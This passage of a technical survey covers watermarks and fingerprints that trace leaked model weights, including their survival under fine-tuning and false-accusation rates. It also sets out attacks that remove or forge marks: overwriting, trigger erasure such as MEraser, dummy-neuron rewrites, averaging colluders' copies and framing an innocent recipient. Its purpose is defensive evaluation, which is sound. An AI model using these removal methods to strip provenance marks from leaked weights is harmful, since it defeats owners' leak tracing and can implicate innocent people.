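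Z = (H − Σμ) / √(Σμ(1 − μ))

H is the number of green words that follow these positions, and μ is the probability, at each position, that the unmarked model would have chosen a green word. A 300-token text might have 110 such positions. If μ is 0.25 at each, H averages 27.5 for unmarked texts, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A text with an H of 41 would score about 3.

WoE identifies the model rather than the recipient, so it is a watermark in the sense used here, but like a fingerprint it must survive changes to the weights. Te Lintelo and colleagues fine-tuned the marked models with LoRA on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Most of the drop in the detection rate occurred in the first 500 steps, after which the rate levelled off. Unmarked models given the same training had a false positive rate of 0.8% to 1.2% throughout, so the detection threshold still worked as intended.

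Two competing marks lost more of their detection rate than WoE, which kept roughly two thirds of its original rate. The rate for KGW-D, which trains a preference for green words into the whole model, fell from 90.1% to 17.2% on OLMoE and from 85.8% to 18.6% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so it kept about a fifth. GaussMark kept somewhat over two fifths, falling from 88.1% to 38.5% on OLMoE and from 86.3% to 37.2% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

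GaussMark's designers intended it for models without separate experts, so te Lintelo and colleagues had to adapt it, and its result depends partly on how well they did so. Even in the best result, WoE no longer detects about a third of the texts it originally detected, after training that someone might do without intending to remove a mark.

### Learning rate, data and steps

How designers choose to train the model as a simulated recipient can make a mark look stronger or weaker. One such choice is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. In the WoE experiments, the designers wrote the mark at a learning rate of 0.001 and then tried to remove it by further training at 0.0002. The lower rate is reasonable for ordinary adaptation, but a leaker could try higher rates and keep the one that removes most of the mark for an acceptable loss of quality.

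Gloaguen and colleagues found that text marks fade fastest in the kind of text used for further training. EditMark stores its payload in answers about mathematical inequalities, but its fine-tuning test used general web text. Training on mathematics might have damaged the payload more, though the existing results alone are not enough to tell.

*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) gives evidence that a mark's survival depends on both the data and the duration of further training. In its most difficult setting, the mark in the language model Pythia stayed detectable through five passes of further training on the same dataset. On a different dataset, it was undetectable after more than one pass. With twice the share of marked material, the mark in another model, LLaMA, survived five passes on a different dataset. A designer could report success or failure for the same method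 by choosing among these settings.

Many fingerprint tests rely on a few public collections of instructions and answers. *CTCC* (2025), a fingerprinting scheme for language models, uses three with about 6,000, 15,000 and 52,000 examples. The largest, Alpaca, also appears in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), where most models kept their fingerprints. Shared collections make schemes easier to compare, but they also let designers adjust their schemes to a familiar test.

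Designers also choose how many weights the training can change. Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026) test *LineageMark*, a scheme for recording the successive contributors to a model, with training that updates every weight. They regard this as a more demanding test than LoRA because it changes the marked weights more directly and widely. In practice, recipients also combine changes, for example by quantising a model and then fine-tuning it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), no standard benchmark measures how marks survive such combinations.

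These tests can show that a mark survives common forms of compression and a typical amount of adaptation, so they are good evidence about recipients who modify a model for their own purposes. They are weak evidence about a leaker who wants to remove the mark, because a designer usually tries a handful of settings, while a leaker can try hundreds and needs only one that works. The leaker can also add a training objective that targets the mark, or overwrite the mark with a new one. Overwriting seriously damaged EditMark when the attacker knew the form of its questions.

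### Survival rates and false accusations

A survival rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often an unrelated random string would score as high. Nine correct bits out of ten (90%) and 44 out of 48 (92%) are similar rates, but a random string matches at least nine out of ten about once in 93 tries and at least 44 out of 48 about once in 1.3 billion.

Fei and colleagues require at least 41 of 48 bits to match, and they report no false matches in about a million comparisons. A random string would pass this threshold about once in 3.2 million comparisons, so a search through 10,000 recipients would produce a false match about once in 320 searches.

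The seven-point drop in bit accuracy from worst-case training could greatly reduce the share of pictures that meet the same threshold. If every bit had the same, independent chance of being wrong, about 90% of pictures would have at least 41 correct bits at a bit accuracy of 90%, but only about 42% would at 83%. The developer could recover some of the difference by generating many pictures from the suspect model and taking a majority vote on each bit, unless the same bits were wrong in every picture.

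Some researchers now account for false positives when they measure accuracy. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), which concerns marks in text, reports both plain bit accuracy and bit accuracy at a false-positive rate of 1%. In one comparison, the paper's new method reached 89.1% by the stricter measure, and the best competing method reached 35.8%.

Whether a mark seems to have survived can depend on the measure used. In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (2026), LoRA training reduced the detection rate from 94.8% to 28.8% on one language model and from 85.4% to 11.6% on another. But the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, was still 0.975 and 0.930. The training had lowered the scores of most marked texts below the fixed threshold, but these scores were still usually higher than those of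 unmarked texts. A developer could lower the threshold to detect more marked texts, but would first have to measure how many unmarked texts the new threshold flags.

The fingerprint in *EverTracer* (2025) had a success rate below 30% after three kinds of pruning that removed between 5% and 20% of the model. Its AUROC stayed above 0.74, which the paper describes as a "strong and reliable fingerprint signal". At 0.74, an innocent case outscores a marked one in about a quarter of random pairs. An AUROC this low could justify further investigation, but it is far too weak to support an accusation.

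A stated false-positive rate also depends on the innocent cases used to establish it. When te Lintelo and colleagues set WoE's threshold using only text from the unmarked OLMoE, WoE flagged about 0.9% of such text but 4.7% of human writing. They therefore set the threshold using four kinds of innocent text and checked it on held-out texts. Even so, text from models that always choose the most probable next word raised the false-positive rate to about 5%.

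A false-positive rate of 1% may be acceptable for deciding whether one text deserves a closer look. But if each of 1,000 recipients had their own WoE mark, that rate would produce about ten false matches per text. To find a leaker, the developer would need a much stricter threshold, and fewer than 60% of the texts from the fine-tuned OLMoE would pass it.

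## Tests by adversaries who know the marking scheme

Designers mostly test changes that any recipient might make. An adversary who has read the paper behind a scheme can attack the mark more effectively, because the paper describes where the mark is and what kind of behaviour or arithmetic it depends on. Without the key, the adversary still cannot tailor changes to the secret bits, but can concentrate them on one layer or one kind of response, and so damage the mark far more than the model.

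### Writing a second mark over the first

*Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2019) describes one of the earliest attacks of this kind. It targets the watermark of Uchida and colleagues, which the owner reads from the signs of secret weighted sums of one layer's averaged weights. Wang and Kerschbaum showed that embedding this watermark changes the statistical distribution of the weights. An outsider can detect the change, estimate the watermark's length from it, and use that estimate to overwrite the watermark with another by the same method.

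The trace comes from how training stores each bit. A squashing function turns each weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 only if the sum grows without limit. The training penalty therefore never reaches zero, so training keeps changing the marked weights and they spread out. According to *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021), their standard deviation grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits. Someone who leaks a fingerprinted copy will already assume it is marked, so the trace matters mainly because it could show which layer to attack.

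To overwrite the mark, the attacker draws a new random key and trains the layer until it also holds the attacker's bits. How much this harms the first mark depends on how many directions the second one constrains. In the layer of 576 averages described earlier, a second mark of 31 bits would leave most directions free, while one of 576 bits could constrain them all. *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (2018) reports measurements consistent with this. The owner misread 31% of the original bits when the attacker's string had as many bits as there were weights to hold it, and 51%, no better than guessing, when the string was three times that length. The same attack caused no errors in DeepSigns, a scheme that stores its mark in a layer's typical outputs instead of its weights.

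Keeping the marked layer secret helps only a little. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) recommends it but acknowledges that an attacker could write new marks into several or all layers.

Wang and Kerschbaum then designed a replacement, *RIGA* (2019), which reads the mark with a small neural network instead of weighted sums. This makes the key harder to approximate by chance. While the owner embeds the mark, a second network is trained to distinguish marked weights from unmarked ones, and the marked weights are adjusted until it fails. An attacker's detector recognised marked models more than 90% of the time without this hiding step, but rarely more than 60% with it. Wang and Kerschbaum also gave an attacker the training data and the location of the mark, withholding only the reading network's parameters. The attacker's new marks of 256 and 512 bits caused no bit errors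 in the original mark.

The hiding step needs examples of unmarked weights, so Wang and Kerschbaum trained 500 unmarked models for each task. That is feasible for small image classifiers but not for a large language model. RIGA also later failed against the rewrites described below.

A newer test shows that a scheme can resist a weak overwriting attack and fail under a stronger one. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin (2025) tried to overwrite the marks of three older schemes and their own, NeuralMark, while retraining an image classifier on a different set of pictures. They varied the weight that training gave to the attacker's mark. VoteMark, which adds noise to the marked model weights and takes a majority vote over repeated readings, kept 98.4% of its bits when both marks had equal weight. It kept 93.8% when the attacker's mark had 100 times the weight, but only 56.6%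 at 1,000 times. Over the same range, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.7%.

The mark had 256 bits, so 56.6% means 145 were correct. An unrelated random string matches at least that many bits about once in 50 tries, so what remains of the mark is useless for identifying one recipient among many.

NeuralMark kept all its bits at every strength of second mark tested. Its owner derives the payload from the key with a hash function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. To choose which weights carry the mark, the owner lines up the payload against the layer's weights, repeating it as often as necessary, and keeps only the weights that fall opposite a 1. Each round of this filtering discards about half of the remaining weights, so four rounds leave about a sixteenth. An attacker with a different key selects a different sixteenth. If the two selections are independent,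 only about one in 16 of the owner's weights is also in the attacker's set, so a stronger second mark mostly strengthens changes to other weights.

This separation depends on the attacker using the filter too, but a leaker has no reason to do so and could disturb the whole layer instead. Yao and colleagues' tests with higher learning rates give some idea of the effect, because faster training moves all the weights further. In the harder of their two retraining tasks, NeuralMark kept 96.5% of its bits at a learning rate of 0.01, with the classifier's accuracy at 69.1%. At 0.1 it kept only 60.5%, but accuracy dropped to 51.9%. A leaker would probably have to ruin this classifier's accuracy to remove the mark, although an attack that ignored the filter would be a more direct test.

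The hash also prevents people from forging keys, which could be used to make false accusations. In a scheme that reads bits as signs of weighted sums, anybody can invent a key that "finds" any chosen string in any model by drawing random weights for each sum and reversing their signs whenever the resulting bit is wrong. Yao and colleagues forged keys by training and obtained a perfect match for both VoteMark and the scheme of Uchida and colleagues without changing the model. Against NeuralMark, forged strings matched about half the bits. A dishonest owner could use a forged key to make a leaked file appear to contain an innocent customer's payload. An owner who wants to be believed should therefore commit to the keys before any copy goes out, for instance by depositing them with a third party.

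### Training aimed at the mark

Many fingerprints for language models rely on triggers. Ordinary further training may leave these fingerprints intact because the triggers never appear in the data, but an attacker can weaken them with more targeted training, even without knowing the triggers.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *MEraser* that most of these marks rely on overlearning, meaning that the model has memorised a link between a trigger and an answer far more rigidly than it learns anything else. They first train the marked model on conversations whose answers are unrelated to the questions. This disrupts learned links in general, including the secret ones, and makes the model worse. They then train it on sound conversations, which restores its general ability but not the secret links, because the triggers are not in the data. The attacker in their tests does not know the triggers,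 the expected answers or the layers involved, and needs fewer than 1,000 examples in total.

They tried this on three models, each marked by three schemes that build triggers differently. IF-SFT uses rare tokens, UTF uses tokens that hardly appeared in training, and HashChain uses ordinary ones. In all nine cases, the share of triggers that produced the secret answer fell from 100% to 0% after the first round and stayed there after the second. The table gives each marked model's perplexity before the first round and after each round. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

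| Model | IF-SFT | UTF | HashChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.80 → 17.33 → 7.31 | 9.31 → 5.35 → 4.48 | 6.71 → 5.53 → 4.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.09 → 15.85 → 6.87 | 5.01 → 8.01 → 4.12 | 5.11 → 5.87 → 4.00 |
| AmberChat 7B | 4.26 → 25.2 → 9.10 | 7.62 → 8.08 → 5.01 | 9.10 → 6.07 → 4.91 |

Removing IF-SFT clearly harmed Llama 2, whose perplexity rose by 52%, and AmberChat, whose perplexity more than doubled. With the other two schemes, every model ended with a lower perplexity than it had before the attack. The training may partly have repaired damage done by the marking, since Llama 2 started at 4.80, 6.71 or 9.31 depending on which scheme had marked it.

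The test concerns ownership marks, but it would apply equally to fingerprints because the attack never uses the mark's content. For the same reason, giving each recipient different triggers would not help. Zhang and colleagues propose training the erasing correction once, on the unmarked base model, and then merging it into differently marked versions.

A model with a success rate of 0% may still carry traces of the fingerprint, however, because the rate counts only triggers that produce the expected answer. The model can stop giving that answer and still assign it a higher probability than an unmarked model would, and an owner who obtains the weights could measure that probability. A mark stored directly in the weights might be even more likely to survive, since this training does not tend to oppose its secret signs.

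To avoid memorised answers, some recent schemes put a text watermark into the model's answers to certain kinds of question. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten schemes, including one of this kind, DSWatermark, in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* Their attacker runs a leaked model behind a web service and knows everything about the marking method except the random choices that produced the particular mark.

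The attacks made all of the owner's test questions fail to identify the model for eight schemes, and 94% fail for a ninth. DSWatermark did best, with 65% failing. An owner who can ask many questions might still be able to identify the model from those that worked. The attacked models lost little of their average score on four standard benchmarks. The attacks exploit features shared by families of schemes, such as a check for one exact answer or test questions that look unlike anything a customer would type.

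Nasery and colleagues note that designers had typically called a scheme robust after testing it against ordinary fine-tuning or changes to the instructions that precede a question. Schemes did far worse against adversaries than those claims suggested, and not only with one team's methods. IF-SFT and HashChain failed in these tests and also against MEraser, which works quite differently. But most of the attacks in Nasery and colleagues' tests interfere with questions and answers as they pass through the service. They leave the fingerprint in the weights, so an owner who later obtained the file could still detect it with the same test.

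### Rewrites that leave every output unchanged

Unlike overwriting and targeted training, a function-preserving rewrite doesn't risk harming the model, because it changes the weights but keeps every output the same. One example is the reordering that the averaging step in DeepMarks partly guards against. Another is rescaling. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 and the next layer multiplies this by 2, for a contribution of 6. In a common type of network, doubling the neuron's incoming weights makes it output 6, and halving its outgoing weight to 1 keeps the contribution at 6.

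Yan, Pan and colleagues used rewrites of this kind to defeat white-box marks in *And Then There Were None* (2022). In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023), they went further and changed the shape of the network by adding "dummy neurons", which together have no effect on the output. For instance, two neurons with the same incoming weights as the original can replace it. If the original had an outgoing weight of 0.6, the replacements could have 0.9 and −0.3, which add up to the same contribution.

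Such a change can prevent a white-box reading. The 576 averages in the DeepMarks example come from 64 input channels with nine weights each. Three extra channels, an increase of under 5%, would produce 603 averages, which can't be multiplied by the secret matrix because it has only 576 columns. The owner can discard channels until the size is right, but has to guess which ones, and each wrong guess misaligns the remaining numbers.

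Yan and colleagues tested nine published white-box schemes, including RIGA, DeepSigns and the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, by adding dummy neurons to the marked models. To give the schemes a fair test, they then restored the expected size by removing the neurons with the smallest weights. For most schemes, adding fewer than 5% dummy neurons still caused too many errors for the mark to count as present. DeepSigns, which had survived overwriting, now had 47.6% of its bits wrong. One scheme, which stores a QR code in the pattern of a network's pruned connections, survived once the size was corrected. In all nine cases, the models' performance was unchanged to the last reported digit. The attack needs no data, training or knowledge of the scheme, so it demands less of a leaker than the other attacks in this section.

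Whether the owner can recover the mark depends on what they have kept. Yan and colleagues considered an investigator who had full knowledge of the attack but not the original model. The investigator could find and merge all the dummy neurons, but the marks of all nine schemes remained unreadable because the investigator could not tell from the file how the attacker had rescaled the weights. An investigator who also has the original marked model can compare the two models and recover the order and scale. Yan and colleagues argue that this would restore the mark with some extra computation, but leave better methods of reversing the rewrite to future work.

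These tests treat an investigator without the original model as the usual case, which may be right for ownership disputes. A developer tracing a leak, however, has the unmarked original. Because the recipients' copies differ only slightly from one another, the developer can use that original as the reference without knowing who leaked the file. This also avoids biasing the fingerprint reading towards any one recipient.

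### Marks tied to what a rewrite cannot change

A designer can also base the mark on a quantity that the rewrite has to preserve. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* does this with the attention mechanism, which lets a language model relate one token to another. In its basic form, attention compares tokens i and j by computing

score = xᵢ · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · xⱼᵀ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, and W_Q and W_K are two weight matrices. An attacker can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix R and undo the effect inside W_K. Both matrices then look completely different, but the product W_Q · W_Kᵀ is the same as before, since otherwise the model's scores would change.

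The owner computes a matrix A from this product and the embeddings of some common tokens. An embedding is the list of numbers with which the model first represents a token. The owner then shuffles the embeddings of other, randomly chosen tokens with secret permutations to form a matrix M, and solves for small changes that bring A · Mᵀ close to zero. These changes are the mark, and adding them requires no training. To detect the mark, the owner recomputes A from the suspect model and checks whether the secret permutations bring A · Mᵀ closer to zero than random ones do. Each recipient gets different permutations and tokens.

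Reordering the embedding channels would still disrupt this calculation, so the owner first restores their order by matching each channel in the suspect model to the most similar one in the original. Two unrelated random channels with 100,000 entries each would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.003 of zero, on a scale from −1 to 1. A channel to which a leaker had added noise as large as its own weights would still score about 0.7 against its original. Real channels resemble one another more than random ones do, but a leaker would have to do a great deal of damage to make them indistinguishable.

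The designers report that the scheme withstands reordering, rescaling, multiplication by invertible matrices, pruning and fine-tuning. Their list of attacks does not include adding dummy neurons. Adding them inside the model's other layers would not change the embeddings or the attention product, so the scheme should survive that too, but this is an inference from its design.

Its protection against false accusations depends on the settings. The mark occupies 50 positions, and the owner counts how many of them rank near the top when compared with random permutations. In the experiments, the cutoff ranged from the top 1% to the top 30%, and the number of positions that had to meet it ranged from 30 to 50. At the loosest settings, an innocent recipient's key would pass about once in 94,000 tries if the positions are independent. With 1,000 recipients, roughly one search in 94 would implicate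 somebody innocent. The stricter settings make this risk negligible, but the mark then tolerates less damage.

The scheme's threat model also assumes that attackers cannot obtain the original weights, but the experiments used Gemma, Phi-3 and Llama 3, whose weights anyone can download. A leaker who recognised the base model could compare its embeddings with the marked copy's to find the changes, or restore the original embeddings, unless the developer had also retrained that layer. The invariant protects the mark from an attacker who has only the marked copy.

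## What several copies reveal when compared or averaged

Unlike the leakers considered so far, who had only one marked copy, colluders have several copies of the same base model. These copies differ mainly where the owner has marked them differently. Without any data or training, colluders can subtract one copy from another to find the marks, or average the copies to weaken every mark at once.

### Subtracting one copy from another

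In the running example, the owner adds a·sᵢ to N = 1,000,000 weights. Suppose the whole model has a billion weights, and two recipients get independently drawn signs at the same million places. When they subtract one copy from the other, the unmarked weights cancel exactly. The marked weights also cancel where both copies have the same sign, which is at about half of the marked places. At the other roughly 500,000 places, the difference is +2a or −2a.

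The colluders now know where half the mark is. Without the key, they can also tell which copy has the plus sign at each of these places and infer that the original weight is halfway between the two copies' values. Comparing more copies exposes more of the mark, because a marked weight stays hidden only if every copy has the same sign there. This happens at half of the marked weights with two copies, one in 16 with five and one in 512 with ten.

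Knowing which weights are marked makes noise much less harmful to the model. A single leaker who does not know this has to add noise to all billion weights, and noise with σ = 0.02 then has a length of 632. Ten colluders can add the same noise to only the million marked weights, where its length is 20.

In many real schemes, comparing two copies is enough to find the whole mark, because it sits in one place. Fei, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Retraining-free GAN Fingerprinting via Personalized Normalization*, mark generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. Their copies differ only in the parameters of one added layer. In the 2026 scheme for diffusion models by Fei and colleagues, without its defence against collusion, the payload determines only 256 numbers: a scale and a shift for each of 128 channels. Comparing copies may reveal less with DeepMarks,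 because the owner fine-tunes each copy separately, which can leave small differences outside the marked layer too.

### Why an average of copies still works

Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks usually gives a useless one, so colluders who average their copies might ruin the model. Fei and colleagues explain colluders' success by mode connectivity, the finding that paths of low loss join many well-trained networks, so networks along these paths also work well. But the paths can be curved, so the average of two unrelated networks, which lies on the straight line between them, may not be on one. Averaging is safer when the models were fine-tuned from a common starting point, and researchers have found that the average can even be more accurate than the individual models.

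Marked copies are even closer together. In the example, each copy lies at a distance of a√N = 1 from the original. The marks are unrelated, so averaging partly cancels them, and the average of K copies lies only 1/√K from the original, or 0.71 for two copies and 0.32 for ten. The average is closer to the unmarked model than any single copy is, whereas noise and further training move a copy away from it.

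Measurements on image generators agree with this. Fei and colleagues averaged pairs of copies of Stable Diffusion 2 marked by four existing schemes. These were personalised normalisation, the 2023 GAN scheme, which they adapted to the new model; *The Stable Signature* (2023), which fine-tunes the image decoder for each recipient; WOUAF, which adjusts the decoder's weights according to the payload; and *AquaLoRA* (2024), which puts the mark in a LoRA correction to another part of the generator. The image error (FID) rose slightly for personalised normalisation (23.97 to 24.19) and fell slightly for Stable Signature (24.06 to 23.82) and WOUAF (23.93 to 23.65). It rose more for AquaLoRA, from 24.92 to 27.79, which is a noticeable loss but far smaller than the rise to 96 after a random reset of the marked module in Fei and colleagues' own scheme.

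### How averaging weakens each mark

Weight i of the average equals the original weight plus

(a/K) · (s₁ᵢ + s₂ᵢ + … + s_Kᵢ)

where sⱼᵢ is colluder j's sign at that weight. When the owner tests for the first colluder in the same way as for a single copy, that colluder's own mark contributes aN/K instead of aN. The other marks contribute almost nothing, because their signs are unrelated. If the colluders also add noise with standard deviation σ to the average, the score is

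a√N / (Kσ)

With σ = 0.02, the score falls from 50 for one copy to 25 for two and 5 for ten. At the threshold of 6 used earlier, eight colluders are just identifiable, but nine are not. A single leaker would need noise ten times as large, σ = 0.2, to lower the score to 5.

Averaging without adding noise doesn't help colluders against an owner who has the original weights and has spread the mark over a million of them. Without noise, an innocent recipient's score varies only because of chance resemblances to the colluders' marks, with a standard deviation of a√(N/K). Each of ten colluders would score √(N/K) = 316 standard deviations higher. The colluders also need to add the noise after averaging. If they add independent noise to their own copies first, averaging shrinks the noise along with the marks, and the score is still about 16.

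A small experiment by Chen and colleagues shows the 1/K fall in practice. It used a simpler scheme than the coded marks described earlier, giving each of 30 recipients one secret direction. A recipient's own copy scores about 1 in that direction and about 0 in all the others. When three colluders averaged their copies, the result should have scored about 0.33 in each of their directions, and a threshold of 0.3 caught all three without accusing anyone else. With seven colluders the expected score is 0.14, and no threshold could catch all of them without also accusing an innocent recipient. The colluders had added no noise. Training had presumably written the marks into the weights with some error, which was enough to make the colluders' low scores hard to distinguish from those of innocent recipients.

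### How many copies are enough

Colluders cannot add unlimited noise, so it helps to measure the noise against the mark. If the noise is ε times as long as one recipient's mark, then σ = εa and the score is √N/(εK). Among M innocent recipients, the highest score that chance produces is about √(2 ln M). The colluders disappear among the innocent when their score falls to that level, which takes about

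K ≈ (1/ε) · √(N / (2 ln M))

copies. With a million marked weights, 1,000 recipients and noise as long as the mark, this is about 270 copies. With noise 20 times as long, as in the example, it is about 13. If the number of recipients grows as some power of N, the limit is of the order of √(N/log N).

Ergun, Kilian and Kumar (1999), in *A Note on the Limits of Collusion-Resistant Watermarks*, proved that, under certain assumptions, every marking scheme is subject to this limit. They had pictures and recordings in mind, but they model a document as a list of n numbers and measure damage by the distance from the original, so the argument also applies to weights. Their attack, the one just described, averages the copies and then adds normally distributed noise. The attacker needs to know nothing about the scheme except how much noise to add.

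To prove this, suppose the owner's test often identifies colluder 1 from the noisy average of K copies. Replacing colluder 1's copy with an outsider's moves the average by at most the distance between two copies divided by K, and with enough copies the noise mostly hides so small a shift. The test cannot reliably distinguish the two averages, so it will sometimes accuse colluder 1 of a leak they had no part in. Any test that catches colluders reasonably often will therefore make some false accusations. Ergun and colleagues consider these worse than missed colluders. They argue that catching one pirate in ten may deter some people, whereas an owner who accuses the wrong person 1% of the time may never again be able to accuse anyone credibly.

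An attacker also can't do much better than this limit against a well-chosen mark. *Resistance of Digital Watermarks to Collusive Attacks* (1998) shows that if the owner draws the marks from a normal distribution, colluders need at least on the order of √(n/ln m) of the m copies to have any real chance of erasing them. This holds in a specific statistical model, but together the two results establish how the number of colluders needed grows with the length of the mark.

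These results settle much less about a particular model. Ergun and colleagues prove that some rate of false accusations is unavoidable, but that rate shrinks as a power of n. For a million weights and noise no larger than the mark, it is well below one in a million, which most owners would accept. The direct calculation above is a better guide to when fingerprinting fails for a real owner. The relevant n is also the number of dimensions in the mark, which may be far smaller than the number of weights in the model. Chen and colleagues give the limit as √(v/log v) colluders for a fingerprint with v dimensions. For v = 30 that is about 3, the same order as the number of colluders at which their simple marks began to fail.

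The proof assumes that all the copies lie close to the original. The owner can change this by making copies that behave identically but lie far apart in weight space. The proof does not cover such copies, and Fei and colleagues base their defence on them.

### When the owner reads bit by bit

Schemes for image generators usually decode each payload bit separately, rather than correlating a million separate differences with each recipient's signs. Averaging copies therefore has a different effect, because the decoder outputs a definite 0 or 1 even when the signal only slightly favors one value.

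*The Stable Signature* models what happens when two copies are averaged. The extractor computes a score for each bit before deciding its value, and the model assumes that the averaged copy's score is the mean of the two original scores. Where the payloads agree, the mean is as clear as before, but where they disagree, a positive and a negative score nearly cancel, and small random variations decide the bit. *AquaLoRA* reports this pattern. The extractor returned a 1 only 4% of the time where both payloads had a 0, 97% of the time where both had a 1, and about half the time (47% and 53%) where they disagreed.

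With more copies, the same mechanism makes the decoder act as a majority vote, in which each bit takes the value that most of the colluders' payloads have and chance settles ties. For random payloads, the expected bit accuracy is easy to calculate. Two payloads agree on half their bits, and all of these survive. A colluder also wins half of the disputed bits, which gives 50% + 25% = 75%. With three copies, a colluder loses a bit only when both of the others have the opposite value, which happens a quarter of the time, so the result is again 75%. In general it is

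1/2 + D/2

where D is the probability that the other colluders are so evenly divided that this colluder's bit changes the outcome, by creating or breaking a tie. For five copies, the other four must split two against two, which has a probability of 6/16 and gives 68.8%.

A decoder could also behave as if it took each bit from a randomly chosen colluder. The expected accuracy would then be 1/2 + 1/(2K), which equals the earlier prediction for two copies but falls faster as more are added. The table compares both predictions with the accuracy that Fei and colleagues measured for three existing schemes, averaged over the colluders. The predictions come from the formulas above, and Fei and colleagues do not make this comparison.

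| Copies averaged | Majority vote (predicted) | Random choice (predicted) | Personalised normalisation | Stable Signature | WOUAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 76.3% | 75.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 75.7% | 71.5% | 73.6% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 69.2% |
| 10 | 62.3% | 55.0% | 63.5% | 62.1% | 60.8% |
| 20 | 58.8% | 52.5% | 57.1% | 56.0% | 57.6% |

The measurements are close to what a majority vote would give and clearly above what random choice would give. Most of those that differ from the majority-vote values fall below them, as expected, because no other string can agree better with the coalition on average than the majority does. Picture quality stayed about the same as for single copies, even with 20 copies.

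The figures for two copies are averages over 20 pairs. Each figure for three or more copies probably comes from only one coalition and one recovered string, because every one of them corresponds to a whole number of matching bits when each colluder has a single 48-bit payload. Random variation in the payloads alone would then move a figure by one or two percentage points, so the differences between the schemes mean little.

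Fei and colleagues tested AquaLoRA only with two copies, and it read 71% of the bits correctly. Its accuracy starts lower, at 95.4% without any attack. If it reads the shared bits with that accuracy and guesses the rest, it should get 72.7% right.

The 2023 GAN experiment gave similar numbers. Fei and colleagues averaged one random pair of copies with 128-bit payloads. The recovered string matched one payload at about 75% of positions and the other at about 83%, and image quality hardly changed. They expected both figures to approach 50% over many pairs, which seems mistaken because averaging would also have to destroy the bits that the two payloads share. If the shared bits survive, the two accuracies imply that the payloads agreed on about 58% of their bits, which is plausible for one random pair. The later test of a version of the same scheme averaged 76% over 20 pairs, which also contradicts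 their expectation.

Colluders can combine their copies in unequal shares. When Fei and colleagues varied the shares of two copies, the recovered payload moved towards that of the larger contributor. Equal shares therefore protect both colluders equally, while unequal shares protect the smaller contributor at the expense of the larger.

### When the decoder does not follow the majority

The majority vote describes these image schemes well, but a trained decoder need not behave that way. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking*, tested five systems that hide a recipient's payload in a sound recording. These marks are in the audio rather than in a model's weights, but trained networks read them much as they do in the image schemes.

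With eight copies, the decoder of one system, TimbreWM, matched the majority at every position that had one. Two other systems' decoders matched it at 85% and 95% of these positions, and those of the last two, VoiceMark and WMCodec, at only about 62%. In another test, Liu and colleagues mixed two recordings whose payloads differed in a single bit. AudioSeal's decoder returned one of the two payloads in 299 of 300 trials. VoiceMark's often returned neither when the recordings were mixed in nearly equal shares, so it must have changed at least one bit that was the same in both payloads.

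That is a serious problem for tracing codes and any other method that relies on shared bits surviving. The results for Stable Signature and AquaLoRA suggest that their shared bits survive well enough, but an owner would have to check this for each new decoder.

Liu and colleagues also found that averaging two copies prevented tracing in 87.7% to 99.7% of trials. This result looks worse than those for images mainly because the study counted only exact matches. If payloads have 16 bits and the bits that differ between two copies come out at random, the averaged copy's payload would exactly match one of the originals only about 2% of the time, even though it would still share 75% of its bits with each.

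### Who matches the recovered payload

With a 48-bit fingerprint, 75% accuracy is too low to identify one recipient from a long list.

Two colluders each match about 36 bits on average. An innocent recipient has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of matching 37 or more, so among 10,000 recipients, at least one innocent person will usually match more bits than a typical colluder. With the threshold of 41 that Fei and colleagues use for single copies, the owner would catch a given colluder only about 6% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 36 would typically flag one colluder and three or four innocent recipients, and the owner could not use the payload to tell them apart.

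The measured detection rates agree with this calculation. Using a threshold at which one innocent recipient in 10,000 would be wrongly accused, Fei and colleagues confirmed a claim against a colluder 41% to 53% of the time, depending on the scheme. Treating the bits as independent and requiring 37 matches gives a predicted rate of 44%.

How reliably the best match identifies a colluder depends on the number of recipients and the length of the payload. With a 48-bit payload and 100 customers, a developer would find an innocent customer with 36 or more matching bits in about one search in 28, so the best match would usually be a colluder. With 128 bits, each of two colluders matches about 96, and an innocent recipient matches at least that many less than once in 100 million tries. The same 75% bit accuracy is then strong evidence even when there are 10,000 recipients. Larger coalitions remove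 this advantage. Each of ten colluders matches about 30 bits out of 48, and about 6% of innocent recipients match at least that many.

These calculations assume that the colluders don't know any payloads and implicate others only by accident. Liu and colleagues also tested deliberate framing, in which the colluders know their own payloads and those of possible victims, and weight the copies in the mixture to implicate a chosen victim. With eight copies, TimbreWM's decoder returned the victim's payload in 92.3% of attempts. This is close to a worst case, because TimbreWM has only ten bits and the test used the ten easiest victims for each recording. For the two systems that followed the majority least, the success rate was about 1%. Framing is much harder if the owner keeps the payloads secret, and the owner may notice it by checking the decoder's confidence. In the three systems with more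 predictable decoders, a screen based on confidence rejected every equal average while accepting about 95% of single copies. It also reduced the success rate of framing to at most 4.4%. The test did not include colluders who tried to evade the screen.

### Combinations other than averaging

Colluders could also take each weight from one of their copies at random. In the running example, this helps them little. Each colluder's signs remain in 1/K of the weights, so the signal is aN/K, as with averaging. But the marks no longer cancel, so the combined model stays at a distance of 1 from the original instead of moving closer. The random choices add some noise, but much less than the colluders would need.

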